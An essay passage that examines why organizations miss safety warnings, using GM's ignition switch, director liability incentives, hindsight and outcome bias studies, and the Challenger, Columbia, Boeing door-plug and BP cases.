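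Employees were also reluctant to put safety concerns in writing. Some told Valukas that they took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. A 2008 GM training presentation advised staff to write "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem". This looks more like deniability than ignorance, since the people in those meetings had heard the concerns.

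GM's in-house lawyers had some of the clearest warnings. Outside lawyers defending the company in crash lawsuits told them that juries might award punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish a company. Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014) reported that the in-house lawyers failed to heed these warnings. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, told a Senate subcommittee that he first heard of the ignition switch defect in February 2014.

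Part of the reason was that GM's lawyers needed Millikin's approval only for settlements above $5 million. Ten settlements of $3 million over the same faulty switch would never have reached him. The rule probably began as a sensible way to save his time, but it sorted cases by what each one cost, so it could miss a danger that several cases had in common.

The Washington Examiner summarized Valukas's findings as "incompetence and neglect, but not a cover-up". Valukas reported that chief executive Mary Barra and other top officials knew few details. GM fired 15 employees for misconduct or failure to act, according to Fortune's *GM fires 15 workers following internal recall probe* (2014).

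This verdict deserves caution, partly because Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator, and that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the dangerous switch instead of a safer one. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle federal criminal charges and admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator about the defect, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

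Even so, the evidence that GM's top executives chose not to know about the switch is thin. Barra took over in January 2014, and GM decided on a recall within weeks, as soon as the matter reached senior managers. Someone who had spent years avoiding the subject would probably have tried to delay further. The lower levels fit McGoey's broader use of the term better. GM benefited for years because nobody had connected the evidence, though it isn't clear that anyone planned this.

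### Does the law reward ignorance?

Lawyers and critics of company law sometimes argue that liability gives the top a reason to stay uninformed. The argument goes like this:

1. A court can hold directors liable for consciously ignoring a red flag.
2. Directors can't consciously ignore a red flag they never received.
3. Directors can influence which red flags reach them.
4. Directors want to avoid liability more than they want the information.
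5. So directors have a reason to arrange for fewer red flags to reach them.

The argument works only if the law has no other rules. Suppose, for example, that a hazard has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an accident unless someone repairs it, and that the repair would cost an executive $50,000 of his bonus. If he knows about the hazard and does nothing, an accident will cost him $2 million in damages, so his expected cost is $100,000. Once warned, he will therefore pay for the repair.

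| When he is liable for an accident | Expected cost to him if warned | Expected cost to him if never warned |
|---|---|---|
| Only if he ignored a warning ($2 million) | $50,000 | $0 |
| Also if he had no reporting system ($600,000) | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Whether or not he knew ($2 million) | $50,000 | $100,000 |

Under the rule in the top row, he is better off if nobody warns him. The duty of oversight makes ignorance less attractive by adding liability for having no reporting system, but with these figures the penalty would have to exceed $1 million before he preferred to be warned. He can also easily avoid the penalty, because Delaware law requires only a good faith effort. If he sets up a system that produces reassuring reports, his expected cost falls back to zero.

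Leaders gain no legal protection from staying uninformed if they can be liable without knowing about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors repeatedly found rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant harm or knew about the particular violation, only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it and that he had not done so. His only real defence would have been that he was powerless to prevent it.

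Park knew about the rats, because the Food and Drug Administration had written to him about them. Prosecutors later used the doctrine against Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. The prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence that the two men knew the eggs were contaminated, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld their three-month jail sentences.

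The responsible-officer doctrine removes ignorance as a defence, so an executive who falls under it wants to hear about the hazard in time to repair it. But it covers a limited range of offences, mainly involving food, drugs, medical devices and some kinds of pollution. It doesn't apply to aircraft design, for example. The fines can also be trivial, such as the $250 that Park paid.

Being informed also carries less legal risk than the argument implies. Liability requires bad faith, so a director who receives a warning and reasonably tries to address it is unlikely to be held liable. The judge in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) dismissed a later suit against directors who had received a great many safety reports. When a claim succeeds, insurers often pay.

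An accident may also hurt executives regardless of the law. If the executive in the example would lose $1 million in pay and shares after any accident, staying ignorant would cost him an expected $50,000, the same as the repair, even under the rule in the top row. If he would lose more than $1 million, he would want the warning. The argument is therefore more convincing for outside directors with little money in the company than for a chief executive whose fortune depends on it.

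Liability probably has its worst effect when a director only suspects trouble. A director who thinks there's a 30 percent chance that something is seriously wrong doesn't believe it is highly probable, so she isn't willfully blind if she declines to look further. An investigation could turn her worry into a red flag that she would have to act on. Boeing's board was in roughly this position when it delayed its inquiry after the first crash, though the record doesn't prove that it delayed for this reason.

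Managers may also send directors more documents to show that a reporting system exists. This protects the directors in court but makes it easier for them to miss something.

### Telling avoidance from overload

Board minutes record what members discussed, but not the questions they chose not to ask. To find out why a warning went unread, an investigator has to compare it with other material the same person received.

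An overloaded executive is likely to miss all kinds of material, especially anything long or badly written, while one who is avoiding bad news is likely to miss mainly the material that would oblige her to act. Suppose an overloaded executive leaves 60 percent of her memos unread, whatever they are about. An avoider leaves unread 90 percent of the memos that would force a costly decision and 30 percent of the rest. The avoider is then only 1.5 times as likely to leave a given warning unread, so a single unread warning is weak evidence of avoidance.

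Now suppose the investigator finds ten memos of similar length, five of them warnings. The executive read four of the five routine memos and none of the warnings. That pattern is about 36 times as likely from an executive who avoids warnings as from one who does not. An investigator who started with even odds would be 60 percent sure of avoidance after the single warning and 97 percent sure after all ten memos. The stronger conclusion comes from comparing the warnings with the routine memos. The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find.

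Another test is how the executive responded when the information became easier to take in. The length was probably the problem if staff cut a forty-page audit to one page and she read it, but probably not if she asked them to go back to the long version or moved the subject to a meeting she didn't attend.

Timing also matters. A $5 million threshold that GM had used for years for every kind of case looks like ordinary delegation, but one introduced a week after a worrying settlement would look more like an attempt to avoid knowing. Likewise, an executive who has always preferred telephone calls raises less suspicion than one who stops using email for only one subject.

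Subordinates can describe what happened to people who brought earlier warnings. Their accounts need checking, since someone who kept quiet may exaggerate the boss's hostility. But if several people separately remember the boss ending the same conversation at the same point, that is good evidence that she knew what they were about to say.

The experiment in which both payoffs went to other people suggests also looking at decisions in which bad news would not hurt the executive. A company buying a refinery wants to find its corroded pipes, because every fault is a reason to pay less. If an executive asks detailed questions about the pipes at a plant she is about to buy, but has never asked them about a similar plant she already runs, lack of time or expertise probably doesn't fully explain why.

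## Judging missed warnings after the fact

An investigator reading an executive's unread memos after an accident already knows which one mattered, and that knowledge can distort her judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when nobody disputes the odds the decision-maker faced. If managers had evidence of a 1-in-100 danger, an investigator with hindsight bias thinks they should have seen a 1-in-10 danger, while one with outcome bias accepts the 1 in 100 but condemns them more harshly than if nothing had gone wrong.

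Most of what is known about *Challenger*, *Columbia* and Texas City comes from accounts written after the accidents, so it is fair to ask how many of the missed warnings look like warnings only in hindsight.

### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), he gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only this account. Each of the other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true.

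In a study by Fischhoff, students who didn't know how a conflict had ended gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Across 24 such comparisons using four stories, the average estimate for an outcome was higher every time among people who had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. One line in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this line's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, an investigator may find one sentence in a forty-page audit more relevant because she knows an accident followed.

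Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of people who hadn't known the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This task resembles that of an accident commission, which has to work out what managers could have believed at the time.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. So a manager who testifies that he had always worried about a part may be sincere but wrong.

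Some of the change in judgment is justified, because an accident is evidence about the risk. Someone who leaned slightly toward the managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk before *Challenger*'s last flight should have been more than 99 percent sure afterwards that the engineers' estimate was closer. The bias is assuming that people could have been that sure the night before.

Later studies have mostly found hindsight bias, though the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as likelier. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations between the ratings of people who knew the outcome and those who didn't. With a gap that size, a person who knows the outcome will rate it likelier than a person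 who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the bias.

Attempts to repeat the original work on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One succeeded, finding a gap of 0.60 among 890 participants. The other two failed. One of them, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a gap of only 0.12 across all its comparisons combined. Both failed studies also examined symptoms of depression, so they may share some data. The bias is probably real, but too small and variable to explain on its own why a missed warning looks obvious.

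### How a bad result changes the verdict

Outcome bias looks stronger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients died from it. The decision scored 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

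Of the last eight students, seven said afterwards that outcomes should not count, though they had let outcomes affect their own ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version and so could not make their ratings match across versions. Ratings of the decision differed between versions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count.

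Participants might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Accident investigators can't assume they know everything the decision-makers knew. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is legitimate evidence when the judge lacks that information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. A commission that finds gaps in the minutes therefore has reason for some suspicion. Once the documents show what information the managers had, the bad outcome no longer justifies that suspicion.

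The same bias protects managers while their luck holds, as it did the spacecraft manager in the near-miss experiments.

### Precautions on trial

The biases matter most when someone may be held liable for the decision. American courts deciding negligence cases often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a flood would cost $1 million and a guard against it costs $20,000, the guard is worth paying for when the chance of a flood is above 2 percent. The court is supposed to use the probability as it appeared before the harm occurred.

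Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. Seventy-six Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. Some heard a planning hearing and had to decide whether the risk of a flood justified paying someone to operate the bridge in winter. Others heard a trial with matching evidence, in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had not hired an operator, and debris had lodged under the bridge.

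According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24 percent of the people deciding before the winter wanted the city to hire the operator, while 56.9 percent of those at the trial said it should have. Most people at the trial would therefore have faulted a city for following the majority view before the winter. The groups were small, and a courtroom may make people stricter than a planning meeting does, so hindsight bias may not explain the whole gap.

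In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999), some citizens eligible for jury service decided whether a railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on a section of track that had been declared hazardous. Others decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages after an accident there. The two groups differed sharply on almost every measure. The results did not depend on whether the accident had caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage, which suggests that knowing about the accident mattered more than horror at its size.

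Exxon, which was fighting a large punitive award, paid for much of the wider jury research that includes this study. That is a reason to be careful with claims that juries can't be trusted, though this study's result fits the independent experiments. Delaware's judges guard against hindsight bias partly by presuming that directors acted in good faith.

### Signal, noise and the missing denominator

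Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examined why American commanders failed to foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. She distinguished signals, the signs that point to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of signs that point somewhere else or nowhere. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote, but beforehand it is obscure and could mean several things. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that her book had strongly influenced his first experiments.

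Suppose a company's staff raise 1,000 safety concerns a year, and five of these involve faults that will kill someone. A reviewer decides which concerns reach the company's leaders. She is good at the job, and passes on 80 percent of the fatal faults and only 5 percent of the rest. The leaders receive about 54 concerns a year, roughly one a week, and four of them involve fatal faults. A reviewer who passed on more or fewer concerns would change these numbers, but the leaders would still miss some fatal faults or have to pick them out from many less serious concerns.

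| Reviewer | Fatal faults sent up, out of 5 | Other concerns sent up, out of 995 | Share of the total that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 50% of fatal faults, 1% of the rest | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| Original: 80% and 5% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Cautious: 95% and 20% | 4.75 | 199 | 2% |

The original reviewer stops about 946 concerns a year, one of which is fatal. If that one causes an accident, investigators will open its file and find a clear warning that she failed to pass on. They are unlikely to open the other 945 files, and without them they cannot tell how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident. Baron and Hershey point out that governments do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turn out well, so nobody counts those warnings.

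Boards and executives aren't excused for ignoring the 54 concerns that do reach them just because most are harmless. A 1-in-13 chance that a concern involves a fatal fault is very high, and an inexpensive inspection could sort most of them. If the inspection catches 90 percent of the real faults and clears 90 percent of the harmless concerns, about 9 concerns remain, and nearly 4 of those are real. Judging a response to a warning therefore means considering the cost of checking as well as the odds of a fatal fault.

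Counting the uneventful cases can also make a warning look more serious. NASA had pictures showing foam loss on 65 shuttle flights, and the foam destroyed one of those shuttles. A 1-in-65 chance of killing seven people is an alarming risk, even though a manager could truthfully say that foam loss almost never mattered.

### The O-ring record

*Challenger*'s O-rings are the best-studied case of a missing denominator. Managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. In the full record, all four launches below 65°F had damage. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 24, the chance that they would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data.

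Edward Tufte, who later criticised the *Columbia* slide, drew the missing chart in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He plotted a damage score for each earlier flight against temperature, on an axis that extended down to the forecast for the *Challenger* launch. The damage clusters among the colder flights, and the forecast is far colder than any of them. Tufte argued that Thiokol's engineers had the evidence to stop the launch but presented it badly.

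In 2002 the philosopher Wade Robison and three co-authors, including Roger Boisjoly, replied to Tufte. They said that on that night the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the earlier flights. They also objected that Tufte's chart mixed the temperature of the O-rings on past flights with the forecast air temperature, and that he had misunderstood the engineers' argument, which relied on hot gas getting past the seals in the cold and on the stiffness of cold rubber. Boisjoly was defending his own work, but the point about the missing temperatures is strong, because Tufte could use the full record that the Commission had since published and the engineers could not.

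In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what NASA could have learned from the full record. Using only data from flights before *Challenger*'s last, they modeled how O-ring damage varied with temperature and pressure. They estimated that at 31°F the chance of a catastrophic failure in the joints between cases was at least 13 percent, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to around 2 percent.

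This estimate has weaknesses. The coldest earlier launch was at 53°F, so the model had to extrapolate by 22 degrees, and estimating the chance of disaster from the chance of damage required further assumptions. The statisticians, working after the accident, also knew to study temperature. But Thiokol's engineers had identified temperature as a concern before the launch, so the choice of variable did not depend on hindsight. The case for delay depends little on the precise number. Even if the true chance was only a tenth of the estimate, a short wait for a warmer day would still have removed a risk of about 1 in 80.

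### A foresight test

The sceptic's case is that some warning precedes every accident, so finding one proves nothing. That is right about warnings in general. But some of them would have deserved action whatever happened next, and five questions help to identify these:

1. Did somebody record the warning before the accident?
2. Did it name a part, a condition or a time, so that events could have proved it wrong?
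3. Did it come from people whose job was to know?
4. How many similar warnings had come to nothing?
5. What would it have cost to check, or to wait?

The table shows the test applied to two warnings, Thiokol's first recommendation on the night before *Challenger*'s launch and the Texas City refinery's safety plan. The plan, which warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", sounds much more prophetic.

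| Question | Thiokol, January 1986 | Texas City plan, March 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded? | Yes, in the charts for the teleconference | Yes, eight days before the explosion |
| Specific? | O-rings, below 53°F, the next launch | No unit, fault or type of accident |
| From people responsible? | Engineers at the company that designed the joint | The refinery itself |
| Similar warnings? | Boisjoly had been comfortable with flights in normal conditions | The site had averaged a death every 16 months for 30 years |
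| Cost? | Waiting for warmer weather | Unclear, since the plan did not point to one thing to inspect |

Thiokol's warning passes this test. Its weakest point is that Thiokol took the 53°F limit from the coldest earlier launch and had no calculation showing that joints would fail below it. But nobody needed to be sure of the exact limit to see that waiting would do little harm.

The refinery's warning fails the test because its forecast was roughly what anyone could have predicted from the site's history for any 16 months. A director who read it on 15 March would have had no more reason than before to worry about the tower, but he would still have had good reason to act, since a workplace where someone is expected to be killed every year or two is in a terrible state. BP's 2002 study was a better warning of the explosion because it named a major incident as the danger, though it did not identify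 the tower either.

Investigators choose which warnings to test only after an accident has happened. A useful safeguard is to run the test on warnings that no accident followed. In December 2002, one such warning was the photo analysts' recommendation, made that October, to class the loss of foam as an anomaly. Managers had not followed it, and the next shuttle to fly had landed safely. The recommendation passes the test because it concerned one known spot on the tank, followed NASA's own practice and would only have caused a delay. Someone judging the managers' decision by its results would have thought it sound in December and disgraceful in February, after *Columbia* was lost.

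A similar check applies to how people responded to the warnings. If their conduct would look reasonable in a year without an accident, the accident is a poor reason to condemn it. Each of the eight missed opportunities identified by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board should be checked separately, since a manager who turns down a request without speaking to the engineers behind it has behaved badly even if the wing is undamaged.

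### Reducing the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias doesn't help much. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier experiments and reported that warning people about it, urging them to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers had all failed. In one version of the trial in the drawbridge study, the judge told jurors to beware of hindsight and to imagine how else things could have turned out. These jurors judged the city about as harshly as the others. Fischhoff reached the same conclusion about warnings in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), but thought that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

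Some earlier experiments reduced hindsight bias by having people consider alternative outcomes, though none removed it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a 2023 study, found the bias alongside better estimates of things people had not yet judged, so it may be partly a by-product of learning. If it is, an investigator can't simply decide to stop having it.

Hiding the outcome from the people who judge is more reliable. Legal scholars have proposed separate trials, in which a first jury decides whether conduct was careless before learning of any harm. Jurors would probably guess that harm had occurred, because people rarely sue without it.

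Accident investigators have more freedom than courts, and could test whether a warning stood out at the time. They could give outside engineers twenty case files, each as it stood before anyone knew the result, and ask which five they would send to the company's leaders. One of the twenty would be the file that preceded the accident. If one panel picks that file, it is only weak evidence that the warning stood out, because chance would put it among the five a quarter of the time. Three separate panels would all pick it by chance only once in 64 tries, so their agreement would be stronger evidence. The method works only if the engineers don't recognise the case, which rules out *Challenger*.

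Before anything goes wrong, companies can ask any reviewer who stops a concern to write one line giving her reason and her rough estimate of the danger. Investigators could later use that note instead of her memory, and in years without an accident an auditor could read a sample of the concerns she stopped. A sample of 50 out of 946 would have a 5 percent chance of including the one fatal fault, so the auditor would mainly be checking whether her reasons were sound.

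A written estimate of "1 in 500" will look damning in court if the accident happens, even if the estimate was accurate. A reviewer who expects others to judge her by results therefore has the same incentive to leave the estimate out as the GM staff who took no notes at safety meetings.

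## What happened where reporting was rebuilt

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board built much of the reporting system it had lacked. In January 2024, a panel nevertheless blew out of a nearly new Boeing plane in flight. Lawsuits and investigations have since made public much of what the directors heard between the crashes and the blowout, which makes Boeing the best-documented test of whether better reporting prevents accidents.

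### What Boeing's directors heard after 2019

Boeing's settlement with its shareholders committed it to a board committee on airplane safety and a new safety organization that reports to that committee and the chief engineer. At least three directors had to have relevant expertise, and the chief executive could no longer chair the board.

According to Zurn's 2026 opinion, the board then discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. Managers regularly reported to the committee on manufacturing risks, recent incidents, and Speak Up, a programme that let employees raise concerns confidentially. They were supposed to tell directors about a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee also received a yearly legal compliance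 report.

The arrangements for responding to incidents worked. The safety committee met within a day of the blowout and twice more that week, and the factory inspection it had planned to join took place on 18 January. After the earlier Lion Air crash, the directors waited 25 days for a conference call, which the chief executive described as optional.

### Four missing bolts

A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra exit. On 5 January 2024, one tore away from an Alaska Airlines 737-9 climbing through 14,830 feet, and eight people had minor injuries.

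The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that kept the door plug from sliding upward were missing before Boeing delivered the plane. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets beside the plug. On 18 September 2023, someone at Boeing removed the bolts and opened the plug so workers could replace the rivets.

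Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which lists removed parts and prompts an inspection once they are reinstalled, but nobody created one. The next day, someone closed the plug without its bolts while nobody authorized to do that job was on duty. The day after that, workers were cleared in Boeing's records to install the insulation that hid the fact that the bolts were missing. Investigators never found out who had opened or closed the plug.

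From 2022 to September 2023, workers at Boeing's Renton plant opened a door plug on roughly one plane in a hundred. Boeing had removal records for only six planes, and the plant was building at least 30 a month. The employee who usually opened the plugs was on leave that day. Boeing trained the others on the job, mostly in routine tasks, and kept no list of which tasks each had done.

Boeing had plenty of warning about its removal records. It substantially revised its parts-removal instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction was involved in 16 compliance issues with the FAA, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. Internal audits and Speak Up reports also raised it. The NTSB found that Boeing's senior leadership already knew about the problems with the instruction and the training. Boeing had begun formal risk reviews of both but hadn't finished them when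 the plane left the factory.

The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's remedies. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, and none cited the instruction. The NTSB thought the inspectors' record systems could not show that one problem kept recurring. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the agency, said both Boeing and the FAA should have noticed the problems behind the accident.

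### Why the court dismissed the claims

Three public pension funds sued Boeing's directors and officers. Shareholders had argued in 2019 that the board had no reporting system. The funds couldn't argue that, so they argued that the board had ignored the reports it received. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the theory behind such suits as stiffer liability for a company that fails again after reforming. The funds' complaint devoted 95 pages to reports to the directors and treated nearly every update on manufacturing risk as a red flag.

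Zurn dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026. She agreed with the defendants that the term "red flag" loses its meaning if it covers everything. She held that many of the supposed red flags were ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, which directors may weigh as they think best. Other reports concerned tools, unapproved parts, debris left inside planes, and retaliation against staff, but the funds had not shown that any of these contributed to the blowout.

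The removal records came closest to the cause. Directors learned from the yearly compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 that Boeing had received letters of investigation and notices of formal action from the FAA. But the funds did not allege facts showing that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so Zurn would not infer that they had known about the missing records. If the reports contained no more than that, they were a good example of filtering, because directors learned that the regulator had complained but not that it kept complaining about the same thing.

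The directors had more detail about stamping, the marking of manufacturing steps as complete, which some employees were doing incorrectly. In 2022 managers described new training and simpler instructions. In 2023 they reported that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn read this as a risk that managers were working on, so the board did not have to act. That makes sense under Delaware's standard, because directors who believe managers are dealing with a problem aren't acting in bad faith. A director concerned more about the factory than about her own liability might have asked what managers would do if the training failed for another year.

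The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. Zurn answered that Boeing had often delayed those targets. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a law firm summary by Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, credits the board with agreeing to slow production for the sake of quality. In the opinion's main example, though, managers had already pushed their own deadlines back several months when they presented the risks to the directors. This is better evidence that managers were cautious than that a report changed the board's mind.

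The ruling decided only whether the funds had alleged enough to continue, so it does not establish that the oversight was good. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing and the directors, say detailed board records are valuable in defending such claims. Their advice is sound for a company that expects to be sued, but it gives managers a reason to produce reports that show diligence, whether or not anyone can use them. The funds have asked Delaware's Supreme Court to revive the suit (Corso, 2026, *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*). Zurn had joined that court before she issued the ruling.

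### What the reports had to do with the cause

Zurn remarked that much of the reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. That alone is a weak criticism of the reports, because nobody knew in advance that the next accident would involve a door plug.

The directors did learn from the reporting about two problems that helped lead to the missing bolts. The workforce was inexperienced, and Spirit's fuselages needed repairs on Boeing's own production line. The danger came from the combination, because new workers repairing a fuselage had to open a part that most had never opened, and people often failed to follow the instruction for opening it. As with MCAS, different people knew different parts of this.

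| Warning | Last level that knew | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction for removing parts often not followed | Senior leadership | Repeated revisions and an unfinished risk review |
| FAA action over removal records | The board knew of FAA notices, but perhaps not their subject | None shown from the board |
| Steps stamped incorrectly | The board's safety and audit committees | Training, without improvement by 2023 |
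| Inexperienced workforce | The board | Updates on training, but no full assessment of the risk |
| This plane's plug opened without a record | Unknown | None |

Boeing's reporting was far better than in 2018, but the table shows why that wasn't enough. Employees and auditors reported the problem with removals, and the company's leaders knew of it. Most of the later failures fit the sixth situation, in which leaders have a warning but don't respond adequately. Boeing kept using the same kinds of remedies (rewritten instructions, alerts and training sessions) and did not check well enough whether they worked.

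The last row is the hardest to deal with because a missing record doesn't generate a report. In this case, investigators noticed the record was missing only after the plug had fallen off.

### What the staff said

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture in 2020 (Koenig, 2024). The review panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed more than 4,000 pages, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. In February 2024, the panel gave the FAA 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

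The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*, some employees hesitated to report concerns because the managers involved had conflicts of interest, and confusion about the reporting programmes may have discouraged others. The panel focused on staff who certify designs on the FAA's behalf, so its findings may apply less well to the factory floor.

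The NTSB interviewed some of the people who built the Alaska Airlines plane. None could describe a safety management system, although Boeing's had been running since 2021. Most thought "safety culture" meant protection from injuries at work, confusing personal safety with the safety of the product, as had happened at BP. Several were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, but others feared reprisals. The NTSB thought the sample was too small to judge the culture and planned a wider survey for October 2024. Factory workers went on strike that September, and the NTSB eventually dropped the survey because the answers would no longer show what the factory had been like in 2023.

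The NTSB instead recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to do the work. This was one of 19 new recommendations in its report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

After the blowout, Boeing stopped work on its production lines to ask employees for their views. They told managers about poor training and problems with the process for removing parts. Boeing's leaders already knew of both problems, but the NTSB reported that they learned more from these sessions, and Boeing used the answers in its risk reviews.

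### NASA's safety offices

NASA rebuilt its safety organization after both shuttle accidents. After *Challenger*, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the head of NASA, and NASA created one in 1986. This channel was formally independent, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for money and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. In meetings, they usually faced people with more information. Staff in that position can be free to report and still have little to say, which helps explain why they deferred to shuttle managers during *Columbia*'s last flight.

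The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own budget, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers of them. NASA built a version in which engineers and safety officials could appeal a program's decision as far as the head of the agency.

NASA's rebuilt reporting system got a clear test in June 2006, when the agency was preparing to launch *Discovery*. Foam had come off the fuel tank again on the previous flight, in 2005. At the final review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded their opposition to launching until engineers had redesigned another part of the foam. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, heard their reasons and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery*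 flew in July and returned safely.

The outcome is weak evidence of whether Griffin was right. But Griffin had the authority to decide and knew who disagreed with him and why, which Jesse Moore had not known before *Challenger*. An independent channel can ensure that decision-makers know about objections and the reasons for them, but not that they will agree.

NASA also changed its procedures so that astronauts inspected the heat shield in orbit on every later shuttle flight, and engineers no longer had to argue for pictures. This probably mattered more than any new freedom to ask for them, since *Columbia*'s engineers had failed to get pictures partly because they had to prove that they were necessary.

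NASA's later record is mixed. In June 2024 several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Boeing thought the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA's engineers were less sure. After hearing both views, the agency's leaders decided in August to bring the capsule back without its crew, and it landed in September. Open disagreement over the return did not mean that NASA had handled everything before it well. The agency's own investigation, published in February 2026, criticised leadership and culture as well as the hardware, and NASA classed the flight among its most serious mishaps.

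### BP before Deepwater Horizon

After Texas City, BP's board followed a recommendation by the Baker panel and appointed an outside expert to report to it for five years on process safety at the company's American refineries. This gave directors information that didn't come through refinery managers. But the arrangement didn't cover offshore drilling, which belonged to another part of the company. On 20 April 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the rig *Deepwater Horizon*, killing 11 people.

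The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill also described a warning that was not passed from one part of a company to another. Four months before the blowout, Transocean, the rig's owner, nearly lost control of a well in the North Sea under similar circumstances. It prepared a presentation on the lessons, but the crew in the Gulf never received it.

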